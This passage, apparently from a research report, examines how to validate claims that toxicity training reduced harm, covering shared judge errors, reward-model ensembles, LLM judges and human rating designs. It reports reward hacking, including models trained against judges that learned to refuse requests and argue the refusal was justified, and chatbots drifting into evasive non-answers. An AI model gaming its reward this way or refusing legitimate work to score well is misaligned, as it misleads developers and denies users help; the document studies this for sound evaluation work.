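A developer who doubts the training classifier's verdict can grade the model with a different classifier. Welbl and colleagues took this step with their output filter. Perspective was going to grade the results, so they trained a separate classifier, based on BERT, to do the filtering. By Perspective's measure, the filter cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05. Filtering the training data with Perspective itself, at the strictest threshold, only cut it to 0.17. (For that method they kept Perspective as both filter and grader, because it matched the final measurement most closely.)

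The fall to 0.05 can't come from errors that only the BERT classifier makes, since Perspective's scores show it too. But the two classifiers are closely related. The BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments that Jigsaw researchers published with toxicity labels. Lucy Vasserman and Jeffrey Sorensen, who co-wrote the paper that introduced Civil Comments, also helped Welbl and colleagues use Perspective. If the filter removed harmless text because of a mistake that both classifiers had learned, Perspective's score would still improve.

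### What a second judge can reveal

Take two judges that score on the same scale, and split each one's error into a part c that they share and a part u of its own. Their scores for an output y are then

s₁(y) = h(y) + c(y) + u₁(y)

s₂(y) = h(y) + c(y) + u₂(y)

where h is again the harm. Averaging over a model's outputs, and subtracting the value before training from the value after it, gives

ΔS₁ = ΔH + ΔC + ΔU₁

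ΔS₂ = ΔH + ΔC + ΔU₂

ΔS₁ − ΔS₂ = ΔU₁ − ΔU₂

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels out both the harm and the error the judges share, so the difference reflects only the error they don't share.

The second judge is still useful. If training used only the first judge, it had no direct reason to exploit u₂, so ΔU₂ may be small. In that case ΔS₂ is close to ΔH + ΔC, and the developer has removed one of the two errors in the original measurement. The other error, ΔC, remains no matter how many judges are added. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by showing that if you add some amount to the true quality of each output and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so you can't distinguish the two situations from the scores alone.

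In the four-type example at β = 0.2, the training classifier's mean score fell by 86%, while the harmful share of outputs fell by about a third. Suppose two other judges, A and B, grade the same outputs. Both treat identity terms and dialect fairly, but only B recognises polite hostility.

| | Training classifier | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for plain harmless text | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
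| Score for harmless text with identity terms or dialect | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score for open abuse | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score for polite hostility | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Mean before training | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.179 |
| Mean after training | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Fall | 86% | 81% | 39% |

Judge A is a different program that played no part in training, and it is clearly the better of the first two classifiers. Its scores still show nearly all of the false improvement because it misses the same kinds of harm. Judge B's scores are close to the true values.

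### Where shared error comes from

Shared training labels are the most obvious reason a second judge may not be independent. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against reward models and graded the results with two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human preference data. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on that data and was prompted to pick the better of two answers. PaLM 2's grades showed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. The judge trained on the same data had overestimated the language models.

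Gaps in the training data can also lead two detectors to make the same errors. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate speech detectors on machine-written text, points out that datasets of human-written hate often leave out some groups, such as refugees. Two detectors trained on such datasets may both miss hate against refugees, even if the datasets share no comments.

Two classifiers can also share errors because they start from the same pretrained model. Most classifiers and reward models start as a language model trained on a large body of text, which developers then train on labels. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting parameters and the sample of text used to train them. They turned each copy into five reward models. When they used one reward model to select the highest-scoring output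 from a set of candidates, reward models built on the same copy scored that output higher than those built on a different copy did. A developer who fine-tunes RoBERTa twice, once for the reward and once for the test, should expect the two classifiers to share errors even if the test classifier is trained on new labels.

Annotators can introduce the same error into separate sets of labels. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuntao Bai and others, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. One reward model provided the reward and the other measured the result. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the model being trained moved away from its starting point. The split could expose errors due to individual labels, but not a bias shared by the annotators across both halves.

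Two judges can be separated in all of these ways and still share a definition of toxicity. Any two that follow Perspective's definition will pass the kindly worded advice to ignore chest pains.

Finally, one judge may be trained or validated on another's labels. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) retested nine hate speech detectors on newly generated text and found similar performance to the original work. People had labelled the original texts, but the researchers couldn't arrange that for the new ones, so they used labels from a language model. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the language model looks accurate in such a test.

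### Rewards that combine several classifiers

A developer can also put the second judge into the reward instead of saving it for the test. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser did this for BlenderBot, a small chatbot from Facebook, in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They combined Perspective with Microsoft's version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, because Perspective is better at detecting open abuse and HateBERT is better at detecting implicit hate. On ToxiGen, Perspective was right 62% of the time and HateBERT 87%. On Jigsaw's comments, Perspective was right 91% of the time and HateBERT 82%. On a third dataset, not used to fit the combination, the two together reached 86%, compared with 82% and 80% separately.

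So the combination is a better classifier. Its formula also shows which errors it keeps. If p is Perspective's score, and t and n are HateBERT's outputs for "toxic" and "non-toxic", the log-odds that a text is toxic are

−0.99 + 5.46p + 1.09t − 2.08n

Either classifier can get a text punished by itself. If we treat HateBERT's outputs as probabilities, a text it rates as certainly harmless has t = 0 and n = 1. The log-odds are then 5.46p − 3.07, which is positive whenever Perspective's score exceeds 0.56. If HateBERT rates the text as certainly toxic, the log-odds are positive whatever Perspective's score is. Perspective gives "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, which would be enough to get that sentence punished.

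The researchers built a third classifier that takes the conversation into account, but it runs only when neither of the first two has flagged a reply. It can catch a harmful reply that they missed, such as one that agrees with a hateful question, but it can't clear a harmless reply that they wrongly flagged. The arrangement therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

After training, the share of toxic replies fell from 23.9% to 4.9% in the best of three experiments. The paper names no separate judge of toxicity for this measurement, so the combined reward used in training was apparently also used to measure the result. After 10 to 20 rounds of training, the chatbot also started to overfit, often answering that it wasn't sure what the user was talking about. All three classifiers could correctly pass that reply every time. The separate measures of coherence and grammar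 rose slightly, so they didn't reveal the overfitting either.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job, with a rule for combining their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three rules: using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores.

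A poor answer might deserve a score of 0.3. If one of five reward models gives it 0.9 by mistake and the other four give it 0.3, the average is 0.42 and the lowest score is 0.3, so combining the scores removes most or all of the error. If all five give it 0.9, every rule for combining the scores returns 0.9, because there is no disagreement to penalize.

Coste and colleagues repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% on the gold score, and by up to about 75% when the researchers had deliberately reversed a quarter of the training labels. The gold score never started to fall under the lowest-score and penalty rules. In reinforcement learning, these rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), whereas a single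 reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

These gains are large, but the experiment favours ensembles. The same gold model supplied the labels and graded the outcome, so the labels contained at most random mistakes, not consistent errors about what makes an answer good.

With preferences from real people, Eisenstein and colleagues got a more mixed result. They also used groups of five. When the program picked the best of several summaries, the choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with five that had different ones. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble also went wrong less often. But some failures got past every member:

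- Trained to be helpful, the model wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Trained to summarise well, it doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the original.
- Trained to be factual, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them.

Each reward model had learned a weak preference from its training data and extended it far beyond that data. Because they all extended it in the same direction, there was no disagreement to penalise. A group of toxicity classifiers that all gave polite text slightly lower toxicity scores could push a model towards polite hostility in the same way.

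How many independent judges is an ensemble worth? If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models were worth about 1.5. They measured the errors against another reward model, however, and they prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like error that all the judges share. The effect can be big. Four judges with completely unrelated errors would appear to be worth only 1.6 if the reference were as noisy as they are. The figure of 1.5 may therefore say as much about the reference as about the four judges. When Afrin and Shihab compared two possible references, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

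The answers to the maths problems could be checked. A small language model attempted each problem 32 times, and at least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems. Selecting an attempt by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than selecting by a single reward model's score. Averaging also reduced the amount by which the chosen answer's score overstated its quality, but it still selected a wrong answer for most of the problems that had a correct attempt.

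### Language models as judges of toxicity

The verdict of a prompted language model can depend on which model is chosen, even though such a judge seems more independent because nobody trained it on Jigsaw's labels for this purpose. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), earlier research shows that language models often disagree markedly about the same content and don't apply one stable notion of hate speech. *Model-dependent moderation* (2025), by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, examines such inconsistencies. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four language models classified three hate speech datasets while playing different personality types. The labels changed with both the model and the personality, and on one dataset almost all the models often contradicted more than 70% of the human labels. The two models the paper singles out have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so newer and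 larger ones may well do better.

Guard models also differ in how much they flag. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) edited the internals of five small language models to make them less toxic, and graded the same outputs with Llama Guard and PolyGuard. Before any editing, the share of outputs flagged was 25 to 40 percentage points higher with PolyGuard than with Llama Guard.

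| Model and edit | Llama Guard before | After | PolyGuard before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, mild edit | 4.4% | 3.0% | 44.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, moderate edit | 2.6% | 2.6% | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.2, severe edit | 2.2% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% |

The two judges gave TinyLlama very different toxicity scores, but both scores fell by about a third. For Qwen, only one judge's score improved. When Beniwal and Singh edited the models' attention layers, the Llama Guard score improved and the PolyGuard score got worse. They think this is because PolyGuard also penalizes refusals and evasive answers. If so, the two judges measure different things, and an average of their scores would be hard to interpret.

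In the last row, both judges give the model a perfect safety score, even though the severe edit had raised its perplexity from 22 to 9,297 and made its outputs incoherent.

Despite all this disagreement, language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculates for independent votes.

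Two judges can disagree often and still share many errors. If each is wrong on 32% of items and their errors have this correlation, both would be wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated. On another 27%, one would be right and the other wrong. A developer would notice these disagreements but could easily miss the shared errors.

The overlap in judges' errors may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Using a second judge with a different design doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the models built specifically to deliver verdicts.

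Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it marks a model's mistake as correct when it makes the same mistake. None of these four studies concerns toxicity, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the mechanism should, because a judge that fails to detect a veiled insult will pass one written by a related model.

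### Do gains carry over to another judge?

The most direct test is to train a model on one judge's scores and grade it with another judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard. It scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a language model.

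With the judges that answered straight away, the reward kept rising while the gold standard's score began to fall. With the reasoning judges, the gains in reward carried over to the gold standard, and the trained models got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b on new prompts. The results differed even though the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold standard about equally well on ordinary test answers.

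When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request and argue that the refusal was justified. These answers got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even though its instructions included a rule meant to stop them. They also got high scores from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a popular benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing tasks and ranked above several far stronger models.

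So the gains held up under two further judges even though they were not real. The first judge was hardly independent, because the training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning. The second was independent, except that it came from the same company. The danger is greater for toxicity in one respect, because a model that refused every request would deserve a perfect score from any toxicity judge.

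Later experiments are more encouraging. *QUBRIC* (June 2026) trained three versions of a model, each with a different language model as judge, and graded them all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three improved substantially and by similar amounts. One of the training judges was also a version of Sonnet, and the model trained with it learned to write longer answers, more of which ran into the length limit.

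The latest such test is *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (October 2026). Researchers improved the prompts of an AI research assistant using judges from one model family, then regraded 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, from another. The original judges measured a gain of 0.069 and Claude measured 0.129, so the gain didn't depend on the judges' family. The researchers also had evidence that Claude was a good judge. One of them had labelled 48 of the assistant's citations without knowing the judges' decisions, and Claude agreed on 91% of the verdicts on relevance and 80% of those on factual support. But rewriting a prompt is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, and 12 tasks is a small sample.

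### What agreement and disagreement justify

If the training judge's scores improve a lot and a second judge's improve little or not at all, the developer shouldn't claim the large improvement. At least one judge's error has changed, but the scores don't show which judge's. Training may have exploited the first judge, or the second may not work on the text, as was likely with the Danish classifier that graded English in *RL-IF*. To find out, someone has to read the outputs on which the judges differ.

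If a second judge also finds an improvement, that justifies the claim that the improvement isn't peculiar to the training judge, provided the second judge works on this kind of text and didn't learn from the first. Whether the agreement shows anything more depends on how much error the two judges share, which can't be determined from their scores. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

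A second judge is more likely to be wrong on the texts that the first judge gets wrong, and those are the texts that matter for a reward. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an open reward model with GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after training on these rankings, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model got it wrong both times. Some of the human choices were probably mistakes, as the researchers note. But a developer who looked for the reward model's errors by reading only the pairs on which the two judges disagreed would still have missed many of them.

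## What validation would support a claim of reduced harm?

We can't measure how much error automated judges share from their scores alone, so a claim that harm has fallen needs evidence from people who read the outputs. The other steps in the plan below make sure that the human ratings test that claim. Each step rules out a different explanation for a lower score.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
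|---|---|
| 1. State the harm, the people and the setting | The developer picked a definition that happened to improve |
| 2. Use separate judges for training, model selection and the final test | The model fits the quirks of one judge |
| 3. Test the judges on known cases, including identity swaps | The judge reacts to certain words, not to harm |
| 4. Have people rate outputs of both models blind, at low scores as well as high ones | The harm moved into text that the judge passes |
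| 5. Report by group and language, with usefulness and topic coverage | Some groups are worse off, or the model avoids answering |
| 6. Rescore a fixed control set | The judge changed between the two measurements |
| 7. Repeat at several training strengths | The result holds only for one setting or one lucky run |

### Stating the claim

"The model is less harmful" is too vague to test. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend narrowing the broad idea to an explicit definition before choosing classifiers or annotators to measure it. Social scientists have long used this method to measure contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of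 those groups can then criticise the list before anyone builds a classifier, for instance by pointing out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

The developer also has to state which outputs the claim covers. Wallach and colleagues distinguish typical use from adversarial use, in which people try to provoke bad outputs. RealToxicityPrompts, with its half-sentences from the web, represents neither. If a model is already in use, the developer can take a random sample of its conversations. This is harder for a new model. Users' messages depend on the replies they have already received, so replaying messages they sent to an older model isn't realistic. The developer can simulate users instead, but then has to check that they behave like real ones.

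A testable claim might be that insults and demeaning remarks about social groups are less common in the trained model's replies to English-speaking customers of an online shop than in the base model's. The developer should write this claim down before looking at any results.

### Four kinds of validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. A frozen classifier can be perfectly reliable in this sense and still be invalid. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and stress that validity is a matter of degree. Four of these aspects are especially useful for evaluating measures of toxicity.

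Content validity means that a measure covers everything in the definition and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a risk score in American courts that uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Counting arrests leaves out crimes that led to no arrest and includes false arrests. A toxicity score used to measure harm has the same two faults, since it leaves out dangerous medical advice and includes harmless swearing. A developer can find such faults without data by comparing the definition of harm with the instructions given to the classifier's annotators.

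Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement gives a false sense of security unless the other measures have already been validated. Two risk scores that both rely on arrests, for example, will tend to agree. Similarly, Detoxify and Perspective both learned from Jigsaw's labels, so their agreement is weak evidence that either measures toxicity well. Agreement with blind ratings by the people the text targets would be much stronger evidence.

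Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't pick up things it isn't meant to measure. Some correlation can be legitimate. Toxicity scores should correlate somewhat with anger, for example, because many insults are angry. But a score shouldn't rise when someone rewrites a harmless sentence in African-American English. Wallach and colleagues suggest looking at outputs that are hostile but don't demean any group, to check that a measure of demeaning text doesn't just measure hostility.

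A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other outcomes that should be related to it. If a toxicity score captures harm to users, conversations with high scores should lead to more complaints than conversations with low scores. The developer has to choose the outcome carefully. Time spent on a site would be a poor choice, because it fell in one field experiment when researchers removed toxic posts.

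Wallach and colleagues argue that a measure validated in one context may not be valid in another, so it has to be checked again. Training a model on a judge's scores creates a new context for that judge, even if the language, users and prompts stay the same.

### Separate judges, tested before use

The first judge supplies the reward. The developer uses a second to choose the final model, for instance by comparing values of β or checkpoints (copies saved during training). The developer holds out the third and uses it only once, at the end.

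Choosing a checkpoint is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally harmful, and chance makes their mean scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest-scoring one will be about 0.019 below the average. Scoring fresh outputs would remove this chance advantage. But if some checkpoints benefit more than others from the selection judge's errors, the choice will favour them, and scoring fresh outputs with the same judge won't reveal this. If the developer sees the final judge's result, adjusts the training and tests again, the final judge also becomes a selection judge.

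Before using a judge, the developer should test it on short texts whose correct labels are known, using functional tests such as HateCheck. The tests should include the kinds of text that training might encourage, such as polite insults, refusals, changes of subject and gibberish. If the judge passes refusals or gibberish, the developer needs another measure to detect when the model has stopped being useful.

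The developer should also swap identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, and do the same with dialect. If the judge fails on some kind of text, people can read those outputs instead.

### Blind ratings of both models

Both models should answer the same prompts. The developer mixes their outputs and hides the scores and the models' names from raters, so that those who expect training to help can't favour the trained model. Raters should judge each text separately, since comparing pairs doesn't measure how often a model's outputs are harmful. Some raters should belong to the groups the model might insult, and the developer should keep every individual rating.

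The sample has to include outputs with low scores, since only these can reveal harm that the judge misses. It's tempting to concentrate on high scores, where harmful text is easier to find. Welbl and colleagues oversampled them and then corrected for it by weighting. If w is a score band's share of all outputs and h is the share of its rated texts that people found harmful, the overall rate is

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + w₄h₄

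Here is an invented example for a detoxified model, with 300 texts divided among the bands in the same proportions as theirs:

| Score | Share of all outputs | Texts rated | Found harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 97% | 105 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2% | 105 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.7% | 45 | 15 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.3% | 45 | 20 |

Raters found 47 of the 300 texts harmful, or 16%, but the weighted rate is 2.4%. About three quarters of that comes from the two harmful texts in the lowest band, so the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of 300. Oversampling high-scoring texts therefore makes the overall rate less precise here. A better design uses a random sample to estimate the rate and a smaller sample of high-scoring texts to find the judge's false positives.

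A model may produce harmful outputs even if a random sample contains none. If 1% of its outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance of containing none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would send 10,000 harmful ones daily. As a rule of thumb, when none of n random outputs is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful rate is 3/n. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 random outputs with no harmful ones among them.

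Comparing two models can take even more ratings. A developer needs about 440 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful outputs from 20% to 13%. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 outputs from each.

### Combining human ratings with automated scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automated scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract the judge's average error from its average score:

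estimated harm = mean score of N outputs − mean of (score − human label) over n other outputs

The label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and N is much larger than n. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 · √( Var(score − label)/n + Var(score)/N )

The human labels give an estimate of the error E for each model, which was missing from the equation ΔS = ΔH + ΔE. The developer can subtract this estimate from the score S to estimate the harm H. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts the method is right on average at any sample size. The basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution.

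In the four-type example, the mean score before training is 0.170 and the true harmful share is 20%, so the correction is +0.03. With 300 labels and a very large number of scores, the interval is ±4.1 percentage points, compared with ±4.5 from the labels alone. The classifier narrows the interval only slightly because it misses half of the harm.

A good judge would help much more. In the comparison of second judges, Judge B recognised polite hostility. After training at β = 0.2, Judge B's scores and 300 labels give an interval of ±1.2 points, compared with ±3.8 for the labels alone. Reaching ±1.2 points without a judge would take about 2,900 labels. Real judges would help less, because the example assumes that every text of one type gets the same score. Using the training classifier as the judge gives an interval of ±3.9, slightly worse than using no judge. According to *PPI++* (2023), the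 original method can do worse than labels alone when the predictions are poor. The paper introduces a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions.

### Why the correction must be measured again after training

At β = 0.2, the mean score in the four-type example is 0.024 and the true harmful share is 13%, so the correct adjustment is now +0.107. A developer who reuses the old adjustment of +0.03 will report 5% harm, which is less than half the true share, even though the figure looks as if people had validated it.

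Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction, which depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful texts it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless texts it passes):

estimated harm = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

They show that this formula still works when harmful text becomes more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A prediction-powered correction estimated before such a change can be wrong afterward.

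The earlier example with 1,000 outputs shows the difference. On the base model, the classifier's sensitivity was 0.8 and its specificity was 0.9. After training it flagged 121 outputs, and the formula gives

(0.121 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.03

Lee and colleagues' formula assumes that the classifier's error rates are fixed, but training on the classifier's score can change them. If training reduced the harm and left the error rates alone, their formula correctly gives 3%, while the old prediction-powered correction gives 5.1%. But if training only removed false positives or added false negatives, the formula still gives 3% even though the true rate is still 10%. In the four-type example, with a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives −31%, which is impossible, so the developer can at least tell that something has changed.

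To support a claim of reduced harm, people have to label the trained model's own outputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a routine check. Before applying an old correction to the judge's scores for a new model, the developer gets trusted labels for a small sample of that model's outputs and tests whether the average remaining error is zero. If it isn't, the developer measures the correction again or makes no claim about the model's absolute level of harm.

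Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts with five versions of an AI assistant. The base version's correction also worked for a near copy, a "premium" model and a version with different instructions, but it was off by 0.31 for a deliberately unhelpful version. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people, and the unhelpful version is an extreme case, so the experiment doesn't show that a small sample would catch a subtler change.

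In the four-type example, the correction changes by 0.077. A check using 50 labelled outputs from the trained model would usually miss this change, because the standard error of the average is about 0.049. With 200 labels, the standard error falls to 0.024 and the check would usually detect the change.

If the developer has to collect hundreds of new labels anyway, it may be simpler to estimate the harm directly from them. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for its corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the same number of human ratings alone. If 13% of outputs are harmful, the judge must be right about 92% of the time on both harmful and harmless texts. If 1% are harmful, it must be right more than 99% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough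 on another benchmark. Judges therefore help least when a model rarely produces harmful text, which is the goal of detoxification.

### Groups, usefulness and topic coverage

A correction can be right on average but wrong for every group of texts. In the four-type example, the average error before training is only −0.03, because an overestimate for harmless text with identity terms or dialect (+0.60) partly cancels an underestimate for polite hostility (−0.99). *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as errors on identifiable groups of texts and corrects many of them together. The method was developed for judges that predict which of two answers people will prefer, so it would need testing on toxicity.

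Each group and language also needs its own human ratings. If a developer divides 300 texts evenly among six groups, finding no harmful texts in one group's 50 only shows that the harmful share for that group is probably below 6%. The report should give the interval for each group so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for safety.

A model can also become less toxic by becoming less useful. The developer should count refusals and mentions of each group, and test how well the model performs its task. Fluency ratings aren't enough. Welbl and colleagues' annotators noticed little loss of quality, yet the strictest filtering of training data cut accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can follow a long passage. An unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters scored 41.9%.

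### A control set and several training strengths

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a model is added to a benchmark. If the metrics for that set change, the judge has changed, and every model needs rescoring. A developer can do the same with human raters by mixing 50 texts from the first round into later rounds. If the ratings of those texts change, the raters' standards have probably shifted.

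Because Perspective is closing, a new control set needs a classifier that the developer can store. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or combining them with calibrated open classifiers.

The developer should also test several strengths of training. In the four-type example, a test at β = 0.2 alone would correctly show that harm has fallen, but it would not show that a much weaker penalty would make the model more harmful than the base model. The developer should train with more than one random seed at each strength, since a single good result may be luck.

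### Cost and annotators' wellbeing

Suppose a developer tests the base model and three versions trained at different strengths, with 500 random outputs from each and three raters per output. That makes 6,000 ratings per language. At half a minute each, they would take 50 hours, not counting extra samples for particular groups.

For large developers, the effect on annotators may matter more than the cost. In Welbl and colleagues' study, 30% of annotators said at least once that the task affected their wellbeing "much more" than similar work without toxic text. The researchers had already limited texts with toxicity scores above 0.5 to 30% of the total, let annotators opt out or split their time with other tasks, and included wellbeing in their training. Wallach and colleagues count annotator burnout among the consequences to consider when judging whether a measure is valid.

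Random sampling helps limit the amount of abuse in the sample, because most outputs of a detoxified model are harmless. The sample of high-scoring outputs contains more abuse, so it should be no larger than necessary.

A small team could limit its claim to one harm, one language and one kind of use, and then:

- download a classifier that played no part in training, and test it on about 100 sentences, including identity swaps;
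- have three people blindly rate 300 random outputs from each model, which is 1,800 ratings or about 15 hours of work;
- read the 50 highest-scoring outputs of the trained model to look for false positives;
- count refusals and mentions of each group in both models' outputs.

The team can skip prediction-powered inference and report the raters' results with confidence intervals. This plan would very probably detect a fall in harmful outputs from 20% to 10%, but not from 2% to 1%. If the team has more money, it should first use it to have people rate a version with weaker training, to see whether harm is still falling.

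### Which claim does each level of evidence support?

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The training judge gives lower scores on new prompts | Training improved the score |
| A tested, held-out judge also gives lower scores | The improvement isn't peculiar to the training judge |
| Blind raters find less harm in random outputs | The model writes less of the defined harm in this kind of use, as these raters see it |
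| The result also holds by group and language, without a loss of usefulness or coverage | The reduction reaches the groups tested and doesn't come from avoiding them |
| The result holds across training strengths and repeated runs | The training method reduces this harm within the range tested |
| Outcomes improve among real users | People are harmed less in this setting |

Only data from deployment can support the claim in the last row, because raters judge texts and can't observe what happens to the people who receive them. Real users ask questions nobody thought to test, try to provoke the model, and may talk to it for months. Once the earlier tests show no sign that the trained model is worse, the developer could randomly assign users to one of the two models and compare complaints, survey answers and serious incidents.

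Complaints alone would miss some harm. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad, so people should also review a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent. Users who leave because the model no longer understands their dialect won't appear in later complaints or conversations, so the developer would have to contact them and ask why they left. Very rare harms might not show up even in a large trial.
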